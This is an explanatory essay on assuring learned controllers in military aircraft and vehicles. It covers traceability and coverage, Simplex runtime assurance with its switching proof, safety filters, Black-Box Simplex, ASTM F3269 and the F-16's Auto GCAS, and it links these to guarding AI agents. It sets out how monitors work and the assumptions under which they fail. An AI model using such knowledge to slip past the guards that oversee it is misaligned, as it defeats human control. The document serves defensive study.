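# What military testing of learning-enabled autonomy shows about assuring AI agents

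## Assurance, testing and learned controllers: the basic terms

In engineering, assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds under stated conditions. Aircraft makers have established methods for assuring software that people write line by line. For about two decades, armed forces have tried to assure aircraft, ships and ground vehicles whose behaviour comes partly from machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a program to examples. Companies that build general-purpose AI agents now need something similar for systems that act only through software. How much the military work can help them depends on what its methods established, and understanding that requires a few terms from control engineering and testing.

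### An aircraft steered by a neural network

Take a small uncrewed aircraft with orders to hold a height of 1,000 metres on a northerly heading. Sensors measure its height, speed, attitude and so on, and these numbers together make up its state. A controller is the device or program that turns the measured state into commands, here positions for the throttle and the control surfaces. The commands change the aircraft's motion, the sensors measure the new state, and the controller computes fresh commands, many times a second. Engineers call the controller and the thing it controls, taken together, a closed loop, because each affects the other over time. With π for the controller and f for the physics of the aircraft and the air around it, one turn of the loop is

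next state = f(state, π(state)).

This formula makes a controller's errors hard to judge one at a time, because a slightly wrong command alters the next state and therefore the controller's next input. A series of small errors may cancel out, or it may carry the aircraft into a condition that the controller was not designed to handle. A controller can therefore score well on ten thousand recorded states tested separately and still fly badly.

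In a conventional autopilot an engineer writes π down as equations and rules. In this aircraft π is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple thresholds whose output depends on a large set of numbers, the weights. Nobody picks the weights by hand. A training algorithm adjusts them, over many examples or many simulated flights, until the outputs score well on some measure. That makes the network a learning-enabled component: a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data and not from hand-written rules. (The term was current in Assured Autonomy, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA.)

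*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists possible uses for such components on aircraft, including flight control, taxiing, camera-based landing and collision avoidance. It also distinguishes networks whose weights stay frozen after training from networks that keep adjusting their weights in flight. The aircraft in the example uses frozen weights. Regulators in the United States and Europe have chosen to begin with frozen networks, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer).

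### Autonomy and AI

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) treats a machine as autonomous when it carries out a task delegated to it without outside control. AI is one way to achieve this. The guidebook's example is a driverless ground vehicle in which learned software interprets the camera images while a route planner, possibly built from hand-written rules, picks the roads. A vehicle with no learned parts could still count as autonomous. Conversely, a neural network on board does not by itself make an aircraft autonomous. Bezzecchi and his co-authors describe a small network from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace that has almost no autonomy, because it recommends a cruising altitude to a pilot who is free to ignore it.

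The distinction determines what testers measure. They mostly use measures of performance for an AI component alone, such as how often vision software recognises a runway. For an autonomous system, they need measures of effectiveness, which concern whether the whole machine accomplishes its mission. The Department of Defense compares the AI component to an aircraft's flight controls. Engineers first test flight controls as a subsystem, but they can fully validate them only through flight tests of the complete aircraft.

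### Verification, validation and two kinds of test

Suppose the specification for the example aircraft requires it to stay within 30 metres of its assigned height in winds of up to 15 metres a second. Verification means checking whether the aircraft meets that specification. Validation means checking the specification itself, to see whether an aircraft that meets it would do what its users need. An aircraft that meets the specification may still be unsafe in some places, because an error of 30 metres is harmless over open sea but possibly fatal in a narrow valley. Verification would not reveal this problem.

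People in the field often use these words interchangeably or wrongly, according to *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from AIAA, the professional body for American aerospace engineers. Machine-learning practitioners also use "validation data" to mean examples kept out of the training set and used to tune a model during development, which has little to do with validation in the engineer's sense. Certification, by contrast, is a decision by the proper authority that a system complies with the relevant law and design standards.

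Testing supplies much of the evidence for assurance, and the military divides it into two kinds. Engineers run developmental tests while building a system, to find faults and check that it meets its specifications. They choose the conditions, fit extra instruments, repeat a manoeuvre until they understand it and change the software between flights. Operational tests use realistic conditions and typical users to judge whether the system works for its mission. They assess "when and where the system will work", in the words of a National Academies glossary. For the example aircraft, an ordinary unit might launch it in bad weather with the radio link jammed, and mechanics who have had no contact with its designers might maintain it. The Department of Defense has a separate instruction for operational testing, *DoDI 5000.98* (2024).

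Developmental testing roughly corresponds to verification, and operational testing to validation. But a developmental test may well reveal a bad specification, and an operational test often finds simple defects.

### Why the methods for hand-written flight software say little about a network

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI built from human-written rules as "just software", to which the standard methods for testing software apply. AI that learns is hard to assure in a new way, and the requirements that DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, places on developers show this most clearly.

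The standard sorts software into levels from A to E by the worst effect of a failure, with A for catastrophe and E for no effect on safety. At the more critical levels, much of the assurance comes from two practices, tracing and coverage. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) states that developers must trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code, so that no requirement is missed and no code is there without a reason. To measure coverage, developers write tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code the tests exercised. As the level becomes more critical, the tests must cover every statement, then every outcome of every decision, and then show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

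This is informative for hand-written code. For example, an autopilot might contain the rule "if height is below 150 metres and the landing gear is up, sound the alarm". A reviewer can point to the requirement behind the rule. If no test triggers the alarm, the coverage record shows the gap, and somebody must find out whether a test is missing or the code does something no requirement calls for.

A network in its place would have source code that only multiplies, adds and applies thresholds, and that code would be the same whatever the network had learned. The behaviour is in the weights. Dmitriev and colleagues treat it as practically impossible to map particular weights to particular functions, so a reviewer could not trace the 150-metre rule to any weight or identifiable group of weights. Code coverage fails for a different reason, which is that it is far too easy to achieve. In *DeepXplore*,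 Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the networks they tested, a single randomly picked input exercised 100% of the code, so full coverage is almost no evidence that a network behaves correctly.

Pei's group proposed a replacement, neuron coverage. A neuron is one of the network's computing units, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The single input that covered all the code activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, so further tests could at least raise the figure. The group then searched for inputs that would both activate more neurons and make several networks trained for the same job disagree, since at least one is probably wrong when they disagree. The search found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network correctly steered left on a photograph of a road but steered right, into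 the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

This is good evidence that the search finds faults, but much weaker evidence that high neuron coverage means few faults remain. The coverage figure also depends on the threshold for counting a neuron as exercised. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so if any degree counts, a single test case again gives 100% coverage.

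Training a flight controller may involve random trials, but once the network is frozen it is likely to give the same response whenever it receives the same state, as AIAA observes. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) leans towards randomness as the main obstacle to assurance and treats the output of AI systems as non-deterministic by design, which seems to be a mistake for a frozen controller. The paper also quotes a better diagnosis from CoDANN II, a report on neural networks in aviation: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". Developers specify what they want, and training produces a network that scores well on examples of it. Any gap between the two can't be traced to a particular line of code.

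Testers worry about sensitivity. AIAA warns that a slightly different state could produce a drastically different command. Much flight testing relies on the opposite assumption, that an aircraft which behaves well at two neighbouring speeds will behave well at the speeds between them. Physics usually justifies this assumption for the airframe, but nothing comparable justifies it for an arbitrary network.

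The problem is easier at level D of DO-178C, where a failure has only minor effects. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a network can satisfy the standard as it stands at that level, and Collins Aerospace and the US regulator have agreed on a means of compliance for the company's altitude adviser, also at level D. The argument is sound, but it works because level D imposes no objectives on the detailed requirements where tracing breaks down, so the trace is still missing but not required. A dedicated standard has been in preparation for years. The August 2025 draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), goes no higher than level C and covers only frozen networks trained on labelled examples. It would not cover a network that steered a passenger aircraft with nothing to catch its errors.

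### What makes assurance credible

DO-178C defines assurance as the "planned and systematic actions" that give adequate confidence and evidence. This definition emphasises process, which is reasonable as long as the process bears on how the product behaves. Once tracing and coverage no longer do so, a developer can complete a great deal of paperwork and still know little about how the network will fly. Credible assurance therefore needs a precise claim, the conditions under which it holds, and evidence from an identified source that others can check. The claim must also hold for the system as deployed.

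"The aircraft is safe" is too vague to verify, but "the aircraft stays within 30 metres of its assigned height" is specific enough. "The network gives the correct command on 99% of recorded states" is just as precise, but it describes only the network. Because the network operates in a closed loop, this claim doesn't establish what will happen in flight. Much of the disagreement over evidence comes from treating a claim about the network as a claim about the whole aircraft.

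The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work and for which its evidence holds. For the example aircraft, these would include wind, height, icing, the health of the sensors and perhaps the presence of an enemy. The Department of Defense estimates that the possible combinations of weather, terrain, traffic, threats and friendly forces could easily run to billions or trillions. No test programme covers more than a small fraction of them, so any claim about the rest needs an argument as well as data.

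A manufacturer's test figures may be accurate, but an outsider who cannot inspect or repeat the tests has only the manufacturer's word for them. To address this, the military uses separate government test teams, who are the main audience for the September guidebook. AIAA describes airworthiness, in both civil and military aviation, as a confidence shared by the designer, operator and certifying authority and built by exchanging information.

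Developers train a network on powerful computers, with tools that may be unsuitable for flight, and then deploy it on a small onboard computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that this move can introduce subtle discrepancies. The European guidance they describe calls for a review of which evidence is still valid after a change of platform, and earlier approval does not carry over automatically. Retraining raises greater concern about whether the evidence is still valid, because it may change every weight in the network.

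### AI agents

An AI agent is a general-purpose model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a cloud account. The model is usually a large language model, a neural network that produces text. At each step, it receives the task and a record of what has happened so far, and outputs a command. A computer runs the command and adds the result to the record. This too is a closed loop, because each command can change the files, web pages, accounts and messages that make up the state. For example, an agent that deletes a file changes what it will find at the next step.

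Its makers therefore face much the same obstacle as the builders of the aircraft. No line of code corresponds to "do not delete the customer's records", and any such restraint would have to be in the model's weights, which may number in the billions. Unlike the frozen flight controller, the model also often behaves randomly, because developers commonly have language models pick each word by a weighted random draw.

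Neuron coverage does not fix the old approach either. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on five language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise added, which suggests that the measures respond to novelty but hardly at all to error. They were better at gauging variety, since coverage rose with the diversity of the test inputs in most of the configurations tried. The models came from families such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA and were older and smaller than those behind current agents, though it is hard to see why greater size would help.

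A company that offers an agent to work in a customer's cloud account must therefore answer the same questions as the aircraft's builder: what the agent will not do, for which tasks and tools that holds, who has checked, and whether the model now running is the one they checked. It cannot take the answers from the Pentagon's September guidebook, because the Department of Defense limited the guidebook to systems that act physically in the world, even though a software agent fits its definition of autonomy well enough.

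## Runtime assurance: a simple guard around an untrusted controller

Engineers can limit what a network can do to the aircraft even if nobody can trace its behaviour to its weights. Runtime assurance means checking a system while it runs and overriding it before it breaks a safety limit. The evidence for safety is then about the equipment that does the overriding, which can be small and conventional.

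### The four parts of Simplex

The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Sha set out the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Simplex, which was not originally meant for machine learning, began as a way to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*).

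Simplex consists of an untrusted controller and a guard, which is made up of a backup controller, a switch and a monitor. The untrusted controller does the main task, such as flying the route. It may be a neural network, an unverified program, or even a human pilot, as in Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system. The backup controller is simpler and trusted, and it only has to keep the vehicle safe, for example by braking. The switch connects one of the two controllers to the brakes, throttle or control surfaces, and the monitor operates the switch.

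In each cycle, the sensors measure the state and both controllers compute a command. The monitor then calculates whether the backup controller could still rescue the vehicle if it took over only at the next check. If it could, the switch passes the untrusted controller's command through unchanged; otherwise, it connects the backup controller.

### Safe states and recoverable states

If the monitor waits until the system is close to a safety limit, it may be too late to act. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial whose lead author works for the US Air Force, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car has broken no limit because it hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time.

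Two sets of states capture the difference. The safe set, S, contains the states that break no safety limit. The recoverable set, R, contains the states from which the backup controller can keep the system in S from then on. Write β for the backup controller. Then

R = {x : if β takes command at x, every later state is in S, whatever the permitted disturbances}.

Disturbances are influences such as gusts, and "permitted" means within bounds that the designers have stated. Two facts follow from the definition. R lies inside S, and if β takes command in R, the state stays in R, because the rest of a safe trajectory is itself a safe trajectory. (Hobbs and colleagues use "safe set" for R and "constraint set" for S.)

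The recoverable set depends on the backup controller. It is larger for a car that can brake and swerve than for one that can only brake. For the car and the wall, a line of algebra gives the set. For an aircraft with a dozen or more state variables, the set is much harder to find. Hobbs and colleagues warn that methods for computing it in advance generally do not scale to such systems and may return a set far smaller than the true one. The alternative is to simulate the backup controller during the mission, starting from the current state, until the simulated vehicle reaches a condition it can hold indefinitely. A ground vehicle might park, and an aircraft might circle at a safe height. This takes onboard computing power, and the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

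### The switching rule and its proof

Let T be the time until the next check, and let Reach(x, T) be the set of all states the system can get to from x within that time under the untrusted controller. At each check the monitor applies one rule:

if Reach(x, T) lies inside R, leave the untrusted controller in command; otherwise hand over to β.

The claim is that a system that starts in R never leaves S. Induction on the checks proves that the state is in R at every check.

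The system starts in R, so the claim holds at the first check. Now suppose the system is in R at some check. If the monitor leaves the untrusted controller in command, then by the rule every state up to and including the next check lies in R, and those states are safe because R is part of S. If the monitor hands over, β takes command at a state in R, so by the definition of R the system stays in S, and it also stays in R. Either way, the system is in R at the next check, and the same argument applies to every check after that.

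*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) relaxes the rule slightly. The state at the next check must be recoverable, but the states before it need only be safe. The proof still works because a handover can happen only at a check. If the monitor has access to the untrusted controller's command, it can also compute where that command leads, as Hobbs and colleagues do, instead of allowing for every command the controller might give.

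The proof doesn't depend on any property of the untrusted controller, so developers can retrain the controller without redoing the safety argument. They still need new evidence that the retrained controller does its job well.

### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on seven assumptions about everything else:

1. The system starts in the recoverable set.
2. The safe set excludes every state that would do harm. A guard against hitting walls gives no protection to a pedestrian.
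3. The model used to compute R and Reach covers everything the real vehicle and its surroundings can do.
4. The measured state is correct, or its error stays within a bound that the monitor allows for.
5. The monitor's version of R lies inside the true one, and the backup controller and the brakes work when called on.
6. Each check finishes on time, T includes the delay before a handover takes effect, and the switch works.
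7. The untrusted controller can influence the vehicle only through the switch.

The last two are partly matters of computer engineering. A neural network usually runs on a large operating system such as Linux, which has variable delays and many openings for an attacker. Nesti and colleagues put the network in one virtual machine, and the monitor, the backup controller and the connections to sensors and motors in another. Both virtual machines run on one chip, kept apart by a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath them. If the network crashes or responds late, the monitor switches to the backup controller.

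The third and fourth assumptions are harder to guarantee because they concern the world outside the computer. A learned vision system may misjudge a distance by an amount nobody has bounded. A software agent's shell or cloud account has no equations of motion from which to compute the reachable states.

### A vehicle heading for a wall

Suppose a vehicle is moving towards a wall at 20 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second, and the untrusted controller may accelerate it by up to 3 m/s every second. Up to 0.5 s can pass before the guard completes a check and the brakes start to slow the vehicle.

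The safe set contains every state in which the distance d to the wall is above zero. A vehicle at speed v needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, so the recoverable set contains the states in which d is greater than v²/10. At 20 m/s that means 40 m. The guard must act earlier, because in the worst case the untrusted controller accelerates throughout the delay:

- distance covered during the delay: 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² ≈ 10.4 m
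- speed at the end of the delay: 20 + 3 × 0.5 = 21.5 m/s
- braking distance from that speed: 21.5² / 10 ≈ 46.2 m

The guard must therefore act at about 56.6 m. Most of the extra 16.6 m comes from the delay. With a delay of 0.1 s, the same calculation gives 43.2 m.

Suppose the distance sensor reads 10 m too long. When it shows 56.6 m, the wall is really 46.6 m away. The vehicle covers 10.4 m before the brakes take hold, which leaves 36.2 m for a stop that needs 46.2 m. It hits the wall at 10 m/s, even though the monitor, the switch and the brakes all worked as designed. With an accurate sensor, a wet road that cuts the braking to 4 m/s² would still lead to an impact at about 9.6 m/s.

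If the designers know that the error never exceeds 10 m, they can restore the guarantee by raising the threshold to 66.6 m, but no threshold is enough if the error has no bound. With the higher threshold, when the sensor reads 10 m too low, the guard brakes at a true distance of 76.6 m, 20 m earlier than it needs to.

### Filters that adjust a command

Simplex either passes a command unchanged or replaces it entirely, which can make for abrupt interventions. A safety filter replaces the command with the nearest one that is safe. To build one, engineers describe the recoverable set by a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Suppose the vehicle's state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. In every cycle the filter solves this problem:

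minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over the commands u that the vehicle can carry out,

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Here u_des is the untrusted controller's command. The first term of the constraint is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. α(h) is large well inside the set, so h may fall quickly there. It is zero on the edge, where h may not fall, so the state cannot leave the set. If there is always an available command that satisfies the constraint, h is a control barrier function.

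For the vehicle and the wall, h = 10d − v² will do. If α(h) is simply h, the constraint becomes a ceiling on acceleration:

u ≤ −5 + (10d − v²) / (2v).

At 20 m/s and 72 m from the wall, the ceiling is 3 m/s², so the filter changes nothing. At 60 m the vehicle may only coast, at 50 m it must brake at half strength, and at 40 m it must brake fully. A Simplex guard with no delay would allow full acceleration until 40 m and then brake fully.

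A filter of this kind needs no separate backup controller. The Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders run their own code on a swarm of small robots over the internet, uses such a filter to prevent collisions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, checking each user's code in advance would have been too slow, and the filter treats that code as a black box.

Finding h is difficult, and so is solving the problem in every cycle. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, write that when the command enters the equations in a more complicated way, the solution time is hard to bound, and that conflicting constraints may leave no solution at all. They also say that small fluctuations near the edge of the set can switch the constraint on and off rapidly and wear out the motors. Hobbs and colleagues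 claim nearly the opposite, that filters give smooth commands and Simplex chatters. The smoothness is a mathematical result that assumes perfect measurements, so sensor noise may explain much of the disagreement.

### Checking the backup plan during the mission

Classical Simplex requires a backup controller that engineers have verified in advance, but there may be no known way to build one for a group of fast aircraft. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) introduced Black-Box Simplex in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. It removes the requirement by checking individual plans instead of the controller that produces them.

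The untrusted controller gives one command. A backup planner, which can also be unverified, adds further commands meant to bring the system to safety. The decision module, which acts as the monitor, simulates the whole sequence, including the controller's command. It accepts the sequence only if the system would stay within its limits throughout and forever afterwards. If the module accepts, the system carries out the first command and stores the rest as its new backup plan. If the module rejects the sequence or runs out of time, the system follows the backup plan it already has.

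The safety proof is also by induction. The system begins with a permanently safe plan and replaces it only with another permanently safe plan, so it always has one. This holds however often the backup planner is wrong, but it requires a correct decision module and a sound model. Safety alone would be easy to achieve, since a module that rejected every command would be safe. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that the guard never intervenes if the untrusted controller gives only recoverable commands and the planner and decision module are both as good as possible.

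The first test of the design used simulated robots that had to cross a circle. With 12 robots, the module rejected 10 plans, yet every robot reached its target. The smallest gap was 1.724 units, above the required minimum of 1.7.

In the harder case, groups of simulated F-16s started evenly spaced around a circle and flew towards its centre at 807 feet a second. The untrusted controller sent each aircraft towards a point beyond the far side, so all of them would have met in the middle. The backup planner used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft designed with two aircraft in mind. When these networks overrode the untrusted controller without any check on their plans, two aircraft in a group of three passed within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, which checked the plans, kept the three at least 1,602 feet apart, against a required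 1,500 feet (about 460 m). In a group of 15, the unchecked networks allowed a collision, while the checked version kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. Nobody had programmed the 15 aircraft to circle, but they ended up moving roughly as if on a roundabout.

This is good evidence that a sound check can make a safe system out of two unsound controllers. It is much weaker evidence about real aircraft, because the decision module apparently tested its plans on the same F-16 model that stood in for the aircraft, so the model could not be wrong. Computing time may also be a problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system made a decision every two seconds. In that time, a single processor simulating 15 aircraft one after another could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each, though running the simulations in parallel would help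 a great deal.

### Handing control back

In early versions of Simplex, the untrusted controller stayed disconnected after a handover until a person reconnected it. This is safe, but one bad command may end the mission. The switching rule already permits a return to the untrusted controller whenever Reach(x, T) lies inside R. In practice, designers require a stricter condition, because a vehicle near the edge of R might otherwise switch back and forth continually.

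*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that returns control to the neural network when the state is well clear of the switching boundary, or when a simulation shows that the network would not trigger another handover soon. The design also retrains the network while the backup controller is in command. During that time, the network's commands are simulated but not executed, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have made the state unrecoverable.

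Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover crossing a field of obstacles. The guard stepped in during 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave about 71,000 rounds of retraining. Without the guard, the network reached the target from 865 of 1,000 starting points before retraining and from 970 afterwards. The number of runs in which it gave an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the improvement may partly reflect the network's familiarity with that layout.

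Phan and colleagues simulated an artificial pancreas in which a network controlled the insulin pump and the backup controller turned the pump off. They deliberately left the network badly trained. The guard intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

They also found that training a network behind a guard can leave it unsafe without one. In one version of a pole-balancing experiment, the backup controller's command replaced every unrecoverable command, and the network learned from the replacement. Networks trained this way gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own bad commands gave none. The likely reason is that the first group's training never included the consequences of its mistakes. A controller that does well with its guard in place may therefore fail badly without it, which developers can find out by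 testing the controller alone in simulation.

### What ASTM F3269-21 requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) turns the design into requirements for uncrewed aircraft. ASTM International, a standards body, published the first edition in 2017. In the standard, the untrusted part is called the "complex function", meaning any function that has not gone through accepted aerospace assurance. This includes learned components and commercial parts whose source code is unavailable.

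Nearly all the mandatory requirements apply to the guard. A safety assessment determines the level of assurance to which the designer must develop the monitor, the switch, the backup controller and a fourth component, the input manager, which checks incoming data for impossible values and inconsistencies. The designer must also measure every delay from sensor reading to completed recovery, prevent harmful jolts at the handover, and make sure the guard's own failures are detected and handled. Exactly one source may control the output at any time.

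The designer must also compute where the guard works. For each backup controller this means finding the operating conditions in which it can assuredly keep the aircraft safe, and for each monitor the conditions in which it can assuredly detect misbehaviour. The guard's coverage is then

(B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …),

where the Bs are the sets for the backup controllers and the Ms those for the monitors. In other words, at least one backup controller and at least one monitor must work in the conditions at hand. Operators may use the system only within this coverage, which makes it a precise form of operating domain.

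ASTM demands much less of the complex function. The standard's main statement about the function's quality, that designers should not use runtime assurance to make up for poor design, is a recommendation ("should") rather than a requirement ("shall"). ASTM is deliberately lenient here so that developers can upgrade the function after certification with few changes to the approval.

The recommendation deserves more weight than "should" suggests, because a better untrusted controller makes the guarded aircraft safer. Suppose the backup controller fails once in 1,000 handovers. If the untrusted controller triggers one handover per flight, the aircraft is lost about once in 1,000 flights. If it triggers one every 1,000 flights, the aircraft is lost about once in a million flights. The proof excludes such backup failures by assumption, but they happen in real hardware.

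Using several guards on one vehicle is more complicated, and the standard covers it only where the guards' outputs are independent. Phan and colleagues' 2017 paper describes a rover with one guard on its mission planner and another on its navigation. When the battery runs low, the planner's backup sends the rover to the last charging station it visited. This works only if the return trip uses no more energy than the outward trip. Only the navigation backup guarantees that, so both guards must switch to their backups together.

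### Whether caution ruins performance

The main practical objection to runtime assurance is that a guard which must allow for the worst case will interrupt constantly and hardly let the advanced controller do its job. This objection has some merit, because an engineer who can't compute the true recoverable set must use a smaller one, and the guard will intervene unnecessarily in every state left out. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would meet the requirements, since a guard adds cost and more parts that can fail.

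Caution does not always reduce performance. In the four-aircraft version of the F-16 simulation, the unchecked collision-avoidance networks kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them come as close as 1,600 feet and diverted them much less from their routes, because it intervened only when it had no acceptable plan.

Researchers have recently tried to enlarge the recoverable set itself. For a laboratory pendulum, Nesti and colleagues used an established technique that fits the largest possible ellipsoid inside the set. The calculation takes little compute, but an ellipsoid fits an irregular set badly. Jäger and colleagues worked with a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. A single recoverable set that holds for every bend the robot might meet is small, so they computed in advance a separate set for each range of curvature. This took about 100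 minutes per backup controller on a laptop. During the drive, the monitor combines only the sets that match the path ahead.

They also used two backup controllers, a slow one that can recover from a larger set of states and a fast one that recovers sooner. In simulation, with both available, the untrusted controller could stray 0.44 m from the path on average before the guard stepped in. This was a modest gain over 0.41 m with only the slow backup and 0.39 m with only the fast one. The robot never broke the 1 m limit in any of the simulated campaigns, each of which had 1,000 runs.

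When the monitor looked one control step (0.05 s) ahead, the simulated robot stayed within the limit, but the real robot broke it in every configuration, with the largest deviations ranging from 5.4 to 11.4 m. The simulation had used the same simplified equations as the recoverable sets, and those equations leave out effects such as wheel slip. With a look-ahead of ten steps, each backup controller on its own kept the robot within 1 m, but using both still led to three failures. With fifteen steps, every deviation stayed below 0.69 m.

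Jäger and colleagues then had a neural network control the robot on an urban track, with a look-ahead of 12 steps. Over three runs, the guard intervened about once per run for roughly a second, apart from some activations at the start and finish that they attribute to breaks in the path. The robot never strayed more than 0.42 m. These runs show that a guard can leave a good controller almost undisturbed. However, the team chose the longer look-ahead by trial, not from the proof, so the formal guarantee covers the simplified robot in the equations, and confidence in the real robot comes from a fairly small number of test drives.

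## Runtime assurance in flight: ground-collision avoidance and the X-62A

The F-16 fighter has a much longer record than the delivery robot's three runs on an urban track. It has carried a guard against flying into the ground, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. Auto GCAS protects human pilots and contains no learned component, so its record shows how well a guard can work in service, but not how well one works when a neural network is flying. The best flight evidence on that question comes from the X-62A, a modified F-16 that learned agents have flown since December 2022.

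### How Auto GCAS decides when to take over

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 G (nine times the force of gravity). The F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings of "altitude" and then "pull up" sounded, and the instructor radioed three times, but the student could not hear them. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as Hobbs and colleagues recount.

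According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the system continually predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares it with a terrain map stored on board. If a crash looks likely, the system prompts the pilot. If the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 G and then returns control. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* adds that the calculation accounts for the aircraft's performance and that the pull-up comes at the last instant. The pull-up corresponds to the backup controller in Simplex.

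The last instant depends mostly on how steeply the aircraft is diving. Suppose it dives at an angle γ and a constant speed v, and the pull-up produces lift of n times the aircraft's weight. Before it levels out, it loses a height of

Δh = (v²/g) × ln((n − cos γ) / (n − 1)),

where g is 9.81 m/s². At 300 m/s in a 60° dive, with n = 5, the loss is about 1,080 m. If it takes a second to roll upright first, the aircraft drops another 260 m. In a 5° dive the same two figures are only 9 m and 26 m. A guard that simply enforced a minimum height would therefore either act too late in the steep dive or constantly interrupt a pilot who was flying low on purpose.

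The engineers ranked three requirements for the system:

1. Do no harm. Auto GCAS must not make the aircraft depart from controlled flight, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in combat and keep close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Auto GCAS ranks avoiding collisions last among its priorities because an unwanted pull-up in close formation could itself cause an accident, and a pilot who gets many of them may stop trusting the system, which the pilot can override. Because of this ranking, Auto GCAS must sometimes leave the pilot in control when it is uncertain whether the aircraft is safe. The Simplex switching rule does not allow this, so Auto GCAS can't offer the same guarantee. The override also departs from Simplex, and a learned agent in the pilot's place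 should not have access to it.

### Twelve pilots, or thirteen

Engineers had tried six manual warning systems on the F-16 before Auto GCAS without solving the problem, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Five scientists at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) came up with the automatic version in the 1980s, and it worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because accident data seemed not to justify it. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the data did not account for flying hours. Once he added them, the data showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots reacting too late or being incapacitated, rather than from combat or mechanical failure.

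Airman Magazine reports that development testing ended in autumn 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. The Air Force began fielding the system on F-16s in 2014, and it reached the F-35 in 2019. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft, all F-16s, and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the difference may be one recent save that only Lockheed Martin includes. Both pilot counts already exceed the 10 lives that the Air Force had predicted the system would save over the remaining service life of the F-16 fleet.

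Counting a save requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. In two cases near the Nevada test range, the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to recover their aircraft. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the Air Force Safety Center said it counted both as saves because the pilots' "actions alone would not have been in time". That seems fair, and the 2016 case is hardly in doubt. The bigger weakness, which Mapes also found in the earlier data, is that neither published count comes with flying hours, unwanted pull-ups or crashes that the system failed to prevent. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain, and AFRL says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. The saves show that the system works when it activates, but they can't confirm the 98 per cent figure.

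The system also depends on the accuracy of its terrain map and position estimate. The map does not include other aircraft, but the system's developers have built a companion system for avoiding mid-air collisions and combined the two.

Air forces evidently find the record convincing. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes ongoing work to expand and upgrade the F-16 version. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported on 2 December 2026 that Israel's defence ministry had placed an order worth tens of millions of dollars for a system that takes over its F-16s even if the pilot is unconscious.

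### Learned agents in a real F-16

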